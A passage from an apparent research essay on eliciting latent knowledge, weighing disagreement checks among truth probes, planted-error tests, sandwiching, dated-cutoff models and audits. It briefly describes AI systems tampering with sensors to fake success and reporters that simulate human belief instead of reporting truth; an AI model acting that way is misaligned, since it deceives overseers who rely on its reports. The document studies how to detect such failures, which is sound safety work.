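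*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers the same shortage of labels in a setting like the diamond vault, where an AI system can make sensors indicate success when it has failed. Its small trusted set contains no examples of tampering, while its large untrusted set contains some. This is meant to be realistic, because labelling tampering requires another measurement, such as a person's judgement, and the method should still work if that measurement can be fooled too. Fake examples might also be too hard to build.

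Unlabelled questions from real users would similarly contain some undiscovered misconceptions, though perhaps only a few. If they contained none, training would include no case where human belief and truth differed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same limit for agents that may learn a substitute for the intended goal. Its method doesn't require knowing in advance which situations distinguish the two goals, but it does require being able to train in those situations with a reliable reward. The paper notes that other assumptions may be needed if no situation available before deployment distinguishes the goals. For truth features, a reliable reward would mean correct labels on misconceptions, which the researcher doesn't have.

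### Hiding part of the model from each candidate

Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed making reporters differ by giving each a random subset of the predictor's activations. They hoped that some subsets would contain enough information to report what happened in the vault but not enough to simulate a person. Reporters trained on those subsets would have to be direct translators.

The Alignment Research Center answered with a counterexample in which simulating a person requires far fewer activations than translating does. Nearly every subset of activations large enough for translation would then also be large enough for simulation.

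Suppose translation needs ten particular activations, while a simulator can work from any one of twenty others, perhaps because the network stores the relevant information redundantly. If each activation has a 50% chance of being in a subset, about one subset in 1,000 contains all ten activations needed for translation, and about one in a million omits all twenty that would permit simulation. About one in a billion does both, so even a very large set of reporters would probably include none whose subset forced honest translation.

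More elaborate patterns of removal might improve these odds, but the Alignment Research Center expects them to fail on the same counterexample. Choosing a fixed subset of activations for each question would require knowing where the predictor stores each fact, and it may not store facts in predictable places. If the reporter selects the subset instead, it can select the activations that reveal what a person would believe.

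For linear probes, the result would depend on how many activations carry each feature. If human belief were concentrated in a few activations and truth were spread redundantly over thousands, random subsets of the activations would be useful. The counterexample shows only that random subsets can fail.

Another group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture. But a reporter can vary its answers without basing them on what happened in the vault, by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its disagreement with other reporters about tampering would then be close to random, and would leave the error rate among accepted answers unchanged.

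### Requiring different methods

Software engineers faced a similar choice between letting differences arise and imposing them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains that in Eckhardt and Lee's model, separate teams work as they choose and any differences arise naturally. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers what happens when someone overseeing the teams requires them to use different methods.

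In this version, each method has its own pattern of difficulty. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that a program written by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. The probability that one program of each kind fails on the same input is:

average of θ_Aθ_B = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

When both programs come from the same method, the covariance is a variance, so it can't be negative. Different methods can make it negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extends a model of hardware failures and also concludes that forced diversity can, in theory, make joint failures less likely than they would be under independence.

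Two human-belief features in the misconception model are both wrong on 5.95% of questions. Replacing one with the candidate that is right on 60% of misconceptions lowers this to 2.95%. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 1.67%, so their covariance is still positive. To get below the independent rate, the new candidate would have to be right on more than 90% of misconceptions, which is more often than it is right on ordinary questions. But a disagreement check can benefit at a much lower accuracy, since being right on 8.5% of misconceptions was enough to break even.

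Littlewood and Miller represent a method as a series of development decisions and show that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. For certain systems that work if any one version works, they find the best way to divide the different decisions among the versions. They find no comparably simple rule for systems in which two of three versions must work, unless they rely on constraints that nobody can verify in practice. A disagreement check resembles the first kind of system, because any one correct candidate prevents it from accepting a wrong answer.

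Researchers could follow this advice by requiring one team to study a model trained on medical textbooks and another to study a model trained on hospital records. This is more promising than giving both teams the same model and hoping that they find different features. It still doesn't guarantee a dissenting candidate, because two different methods may tend to err on the same questions. Popov and Strigini (1998) add in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that both earlier models describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of programs, but someone relying on a disagreement check needs to know about the particular candidates in it.

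### Does forced disagreement follow irrelevant features?

The main objection to training candidates to disagree is that they may do so in some easier way than by learning the truth. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found this problem in sets of networks trained together to minimise the error of their combined output. That error equals the networks' average individual error minus a measure of their diversity, so training can reduce it by making the networks differ. For example, if one network added 5 to every prediction and another subtracted 5, they would look more diverse, but their average would stay the same. In the experiments, joint training inflated diversity early on, and the jointly trained networks did worse on new data than networks trained separately.

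Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in D-BAT. If the unlabelled examples are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the second model can learn to do so, matching the first model's predictions on labelled examples and disagreeing with them on the rest. A probe for truth features might be able to make the same distinction, because the trusted labels would cover familiar, easy questions and the unlabelled questions would be harder.

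This may happen less with probes. A linear probe can't easily copy another on easy questions and reverse it on hard ones. Both texts of a contrast pair also share the same question difficulty, so a probe that read only difficulty would break the rule that the two texts must get opposite answers. But a network could represent truth in combination with another property, so that the signal reverses when that property changes. Probes on early layers already show such a reversal with negated statements. A similar feature that reversed between easy and hard questions would match the trusted labels, pass the consistency rules and give the wrong answers on hard questions.

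The training method can also help. D-BAT trains its models one after another, so the first model can't adjust to make the second look different. DivDis trains its heads together, but its penalty doesn't reward exact opposites. But neither feature directs a new candidate toward truth. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large set of very different candidates can contain none that does better than chance.

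A case with four questions shows how. Suppose the correct answer to each is "yes", and seven candidates give these answers, with Y for "yes" and N for "no":

YYNN, YNYN, YNNY, NNYY, NYNY, NYYN, NNNN

Any two candidates agree on at most two of the four questions, and none is right on more than two. A researcher would have no good candidate to choose. A disagreement check would flag all four questions, which is safe but not useful.

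Benoit and colleagues conclude that DivDis and D-BAT succeed because the networks they use already favour helpful features. In one experiment, they kept the labelled images the same and changed the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple network reached 89.2% accuracy and a more elaborate image network reached 56.7%. With another set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the elaborate one 77.0%. Training more models didn't compensate for a poor choice of network. On the bird pictures, D-BAT's best model scored 57.1% whether the researchers trained two, three, four or five models.

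A search for truth features is also inherently biased toward salient features. After human belief, the next feature it finds may track political leaning or how pleasant a statement sounds. We can rule out such a feature if it conflicts with trusted labels, but those labels can't show whether a remaining candidate will disagree with human belief on a misconception for a good reason.

With small decision trees, researchers don't have to force candidates to disagree. *REALITrees* (2026) lists every tree that performs nearly as well as the best one, so the trees disagree only where the data support more than one good answer. Listing probes this way would be much harder, because their weights can vary continuously across thousands of activations. The list would also include many probes whose differences have nothing to do with truth.

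The disagreement check has one advantage over methods that must produce a single answer. An irrelevant candidate can waste people's time, but it can't make the system accept a wrong answer that it would otherwise have flagged. If a researcher adds one useful dissenter and one coin flip to the three human-belief features, 3.1% of accepted answers are wrong, the same as without the coin flip. But the system flags more answers with each coin flip added, and with ten it would accept fewer than one in 1,000. Forced disagreement is therefore practical only if most of the irrelevant candidates can be removed, or if they rarely dissent.

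Useful disagreement may also be harder to produce with probes than results from image recognition suggest. Pagliardini and colleagues criticise an earlier method for relying on a fixed network, because its classifiers can't use features the network has discarded. D-BAT avoids this by training each model separately on the original images. A probe, however, has to use the activations of an already trained language model. If those activations don't encode the fact that cholera spreads through water, training another probe to disagree about cholera can't recover it.

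## How can one test whether a silent check means anything?

A researcher can test a disagreement check by giving it questions whose popular answer is false and counting how often it accepts that answer. This works only for errors that someone has already found. Canavan and colleagues warned that failures elsewhere can go unnoticed because nobody has the correct answers.

### Planting known errors

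A planted question counts as a silent failure if every candidate gives the popular false answer. A flag or a unanimous correct answer counts as a success. The silent rate is the share of planted questions that are silent failures.

If the true silent rate is s, the probability of no silent failure in n independent questions is (1 − s)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for s gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

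s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, the limit is 4.9%. If a set of candidates had a higher silent rate, the chance of seeing no silent failures in 60 questions would be less than 5%.

| Planted questions | Silent failures | Silent rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These figures hold only if the questions are independent. If the 60 questions are five rewordings each of 12 myths, and the candidates treat all five alike, the test covers only 12 cases and the limit is 22%. The figures also don't hold if the researcher used the planted questions to choose the candidates. A set of candidates with a silent rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of a clean result, so a researcher who tries 20 such sets has about a 61% chance of finding at least one that passes by luck.

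A low silent rate is also not enough by itself, because ten candidates that answered by coin flip would very probably have one, even though their disagreement would be random. The researcher therefore needs control questions, on which the popular answer is right, and the check has to flag planted questions more often than controls.

### A list of known misconceptions tests for expert belief

The bound covers only errors like the planted ones, and a researcher can't plant a misconception that nobody has noticed. Someone, usually an expert, has already corrected each item on the list.

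In the 1840 example, the set that included the scholars' feature might have flagged the whale claim and 59 other planted errors like it. It would still have accepted the cholera claim, which the researcher had no reason to put on the list.

So a clean result shows that at least one candidate departs from lay opinion. A feature for expert opinion can do that without tracking the truth any further than experts do. If experts share a fifth of the misconceptions that users ask about, and the set is silent on all of those, its silent rate on these misconceptions is at least 20%, regardless of the planted test's result.

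It helps to record which candidate differed from the others each time. If the same one caused all 60 flags, the set depends on that candidate to catch errors, and the researcher can examine it more closely. The record alone won't show whether that candidate tracks what experts believe or the model's own view, since either kind would differ from the others about the whale.

### How good is TruthfulQA as a source of planted errors?

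TruthfulQA, the set of misconception questions from the probe experiments, is the obvious place to look. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions themselves, including one on whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried the first ones on GPT-3, a language model of the time, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. Each question has true and false reference answers and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page.

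Here, the human-belief feature tracks lay opinion, and the published sources supply the truth. One outside checker chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7%. Another person answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They suspect that some of the disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes. If a person with a search engine can get 94% right in about two minutes each, the corrections are easy to find, and the training data of a model trained on web text probably includes them.

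Selecting questions that GPT-3 got wrong could also have favoured odd phrasing over real misconceptions. To check for this, Lin and colleagues turned a set of questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better on the edited questions but worse on the originals, so the form of the questions was probably not the main problem. Edited questions like these would make good controls for a disagreement check because they closely resemble the planted ones.

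In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, several of the wrong options could be paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. It also reports that larger models no longer do worse than smaller ones, and that developers may target TruthfulQA or similar questions when training models. If so, a model may have learned the corrections to these particular myths, and a check that flags these myths could still miss others.

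The two-answer version has its own flaw, which is that an answer's wording helps predict whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of wording, including an answer's length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Without seeing the question, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Leaving out the count of negations lowered this to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This makes sense for a collection of myths, since the right response to a myth is often "no".

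In a planted test, a candidate could therefore dissent for the wrong reason. If all the other candidates accept the popular answers, a candidate that relied on these wording cues and rejected 69% of those answers would cut the silent rate from 100% to about 31%. Checking candidates against trusted labels on ordinary facts should remove one that relies only on wording, but it might not remove one that combines wording with something useful on easy questions.

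As a partial remedy, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pairs that most strengthened the pattern, and added some back where this did no harm, until 476 of the 790 pairs remained. On those, the six features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.528. They also built 131 pairs in which the false answer has the wording typical of a true one. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B got 27% of these right after training on the full set and 45% after training on the cleaned one. A researcher could use such reversed pairs to test whether a dissenting candidate follows wording. If it does, it should agree with the false answer in these pairs instead of dissenting.

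### Letting a less informed group stand in for humanity

A planted test could come closer to the real problem if the people supplying the labels made mistakes they couldn't detect. A researcher can arrange this by having a less informed group stand in for humanity. For example, people without medical training could supply all the trusted labels for a set of medical questions, while doctors hold back the correct answers for scoring. This is called sandwiching, because the model's knowledge lies between that of the two groups.

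The human-belief features are then those that track the untrained group's answers, and the doctors' answers count as the truth. This shows realistically how trusted labels fail, because the labellers will confidently record their own misconceptions. The researcher can see whether filtering by those labels removes the correct candidate, and how often the remaining candidates agree on a lay error.

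However, the model has read what doctors write, so its activations probably contain a feature for medical opinion, and this feature can raise the flags. Removing every candidate that matches the doctors would also remove any that tracked the truth, because the doctors' answers are the standard of truth in this experiment. To separate a feature for truth from one for medical opinion, the researcher needs a model that has never read the correction.

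### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Several groups have recently trained language models only on old text. With such a model, we can use the experts of the period to represent humanity and later science to judge what was true. This is the only material considered here in which real experts shared the error and the model shouldn't have read the correction.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model whose training text ends in 1930. Luo and colleagues compared these and similar models on their recall of historical events. Their looser measure required an answer to give some information beyond the question, and their stricter measure also required the correct year. They also gave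 the models multiple-choice science questions from school tests.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Earlier events recalled (loose) | Later events recalled (loose) | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |

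The recall figures are for versions trained to follow instructions, and the science scores are for the versions before that training. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4% on the same science questions.

These evaluations measure knowledge and surprise but do not search for truth-like features, which a researcher could do next. Sturgeon and colleagues have already written suitable statements for their historical characters, with 120 in each category per character. The statements include claims that people accepted then but reject now, as well as claims that people rejected then but accept now. A test needs both kinds, because a candidate that tended to classify everything as false would pass a test that used only the first.

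What silence means depends on the statements tested. Biologists in the 1920s came to accept that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and better methods did not establish the correct number, 46, until 1956. If every candidate in a model trained on text up to 1930 classifies 48 as correct, the search has missed nothing, because the text held no good reason to believe 46. The belief that continents never move is a better test for a model trained on text up to 1913. Most geologists held that belief, but descriptions of matching fossils on different continents were already in print, so a capable enough model might have concluded that continents move.

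Today's dated models are probably not capable enough for this test. A model that gets fewer than half of the easy school questions right is unlikely to have reasoned better than the geologists of its time. If its candidates all share the geologists' mistake, that shows a silent failure can happen, but it is weak evidence about a model that knows more than people. A candidate that disagreed would be more informative, if the correction had not leaked into the training text.

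Leaks are hard to rule out. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library's date records, which can give the year a journal began instead of the year a volume appeared. Talkie could name who was the American president in 1936. Its text came from scans, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that Talkie's developers used conventional text-recognition software because newer AI-based tools can insert modern facts. Training a model to follow instructions is another risk, since modern models often write the examples or grade the answers. Probes don't need a model that can hold a conversation, so a researcher can avoid this risk by probing the version from before that training.

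Researchers can check a model's cutoff by measuring how improbable descriptions of events from each year are under the model. Luo and colleagues found that this improbability began to rise around the cutoff for the historical models and stayed flat for a modern one. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, reports a similar rise in models of older text whose training did not end at that point. Luo and colleagues also say that this measure cannot rule out leaks, so they tested recall too. Neither method would easily detect a leaked scientific opinion.

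Asking a modern model to pretend it is 1913 is not a substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the question depends on that knowledge only indirectly.

Models with more recent training cutoffs could be stronger. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for each year between 2000 and 2024, although the largest has only 4 billion parameters. A researcher could take a claim that scientists overturned in 2015, for example, and compare the candidate features in models with cutoffs before and after that year. If the check is silent in the earlier model but flags the claim in the later one, it probably does so because the later model was trained on text containing the correction.

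Ordinary models don't always reflect corrections. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats a claim without properly accounting for its later revision or retraction. Using retracted papers as test material requires care, because a claim might still be true even if a journal retracted the paper for unsound data.

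### Building the false belief into the model

Researchers can also create the misconception themselves, as they did with the quirky models and the implanted facts described earlier. The name Bob or the invented documents then stand in for human belief, and the researchers know the truth because they chose the falsehood. They can plant as many errors as they need, including errors that no expert has ever corrected.

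The drawback is that the result depends on what else the researchers put into the training data. If every document on a subject repeats the falsehood, the model may have no evidence against it, and the researchers can learn nothing about the search from its silence. If the model learned the truth beforehand, a flag may come from that older knowledge. A closer imitation of the cholera case would combine documents in which people assert the falsehood with raw records from which the truth follows, but include no text that draws the conclusion. The researchers could then vary the amount of evidence and see when, if ever, a dissenting candidate appears.

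| Test material | Who plays the part of humanity | How researchers know the truth | Main reason a pass may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-style questions | Laypeople | Published sources | A candidate follows expert opinion or the wording |
| Less informed labellers | The untrained group | Experts whose answers the researchers hold back | A candidate follows the experts |
| Models with dated text | Experts of the period | Later science | The correction leaked into the training data |
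| Models with a built-in falsehood | A named character or invented documents | The researchers chose the falsehood | The model knew the truth before the extra training |

### Where to spend trusted labels

Planted tests use questions that researchers pick. To learn how often the check fails on the questions users ask, people have to label real answers, and they can supply only a few trusted labels. Some of those labels need to go to unflagged questions, even though the system sends the flagged ones for review, because labels on flagged questions can't show how often the check misses an error.

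Labels on flagged questions can never reveal a shared error, because when candidates disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is right. These labels still help settle the flagged questions and find candidates that dissent without good reason. But if people label nothing else, their records will look the same whether the rate of shared errors is zero or 30%.

A researcher can instead audit a random sample of the accepted answers. In the misconception model with three candidates, the system flags 256 of 1,000 questions and accepts 744 answers, of which 51 are shared errors. A random sample of 60 accepted answers should contain about four of these errors, with about a 1% chance of containing none. Spending the same 60 labels on flagged questions would find none of them, because all 51 are among the accepted answers.

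The same formula as before gives the required audit size. If 5% of accepted answers are shared errors, the probability that an audit of n answers includes none of them is 0.95^n.

| Accepted answers audited | Chance of finding at least one shared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

An audit of 59 answers is enough to detect an error rate of 5% with 95% probability. Measuring that rate precisely takes many more answers. If the researcher finds four errors in 60 answers, the estimate is 6.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%.

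Sampling more heavily where errors seem likely can reduce the number of labels needed. If 100 of the 744 accepted answers concern disputed science and 40 of those are wrong, labeling six of those 100 at random has a 95% chance of finding an error. To estimate the overall error rate, the researcher would have to weight the groups by size. The researcher should still sample the other answers, because the disputed group won't include misconceptions that nobody suspects.

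The sample also has to stay random during labelling. Auditors will find some of the sampled answers too hard to check, and replacing those with easier ones would again limit the test to what people already know. If they can settle only 39 of 59 answers and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 7.4%, and it applies only to the kind of answers they can settle.

Auditors may share the candidates' errors even when they feel sure. If the true rate of shared errors is 5% but auditors would recognise only one in five, the rate they can detect is 1%, and they need to check 299 labels instead of 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If they hold every misconception that the candidates hold, they will approve all the wrong answers however many they check.

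Random mistakes in the labels matter much less. Hossain and colleagues used a small trusted set to measure shared errors among AI judges and choose a voting rule. When they reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the average measured correlation between the judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

At least part of the audit should use labels based on something other than opinion, such as a measurement, an experiment or a later event that settles the question, to catch errors that the auditors share. This is slow and limits how many answers an audit can cover. In 1840, asking another 59 physicians about cholera would mostly have confirmed the wrong answer. Comparing deaths among households with different water supplies could have exposed the error, as the physician John Snow showed in London in the 1850s, but his comparison required a large investigation for a single question.
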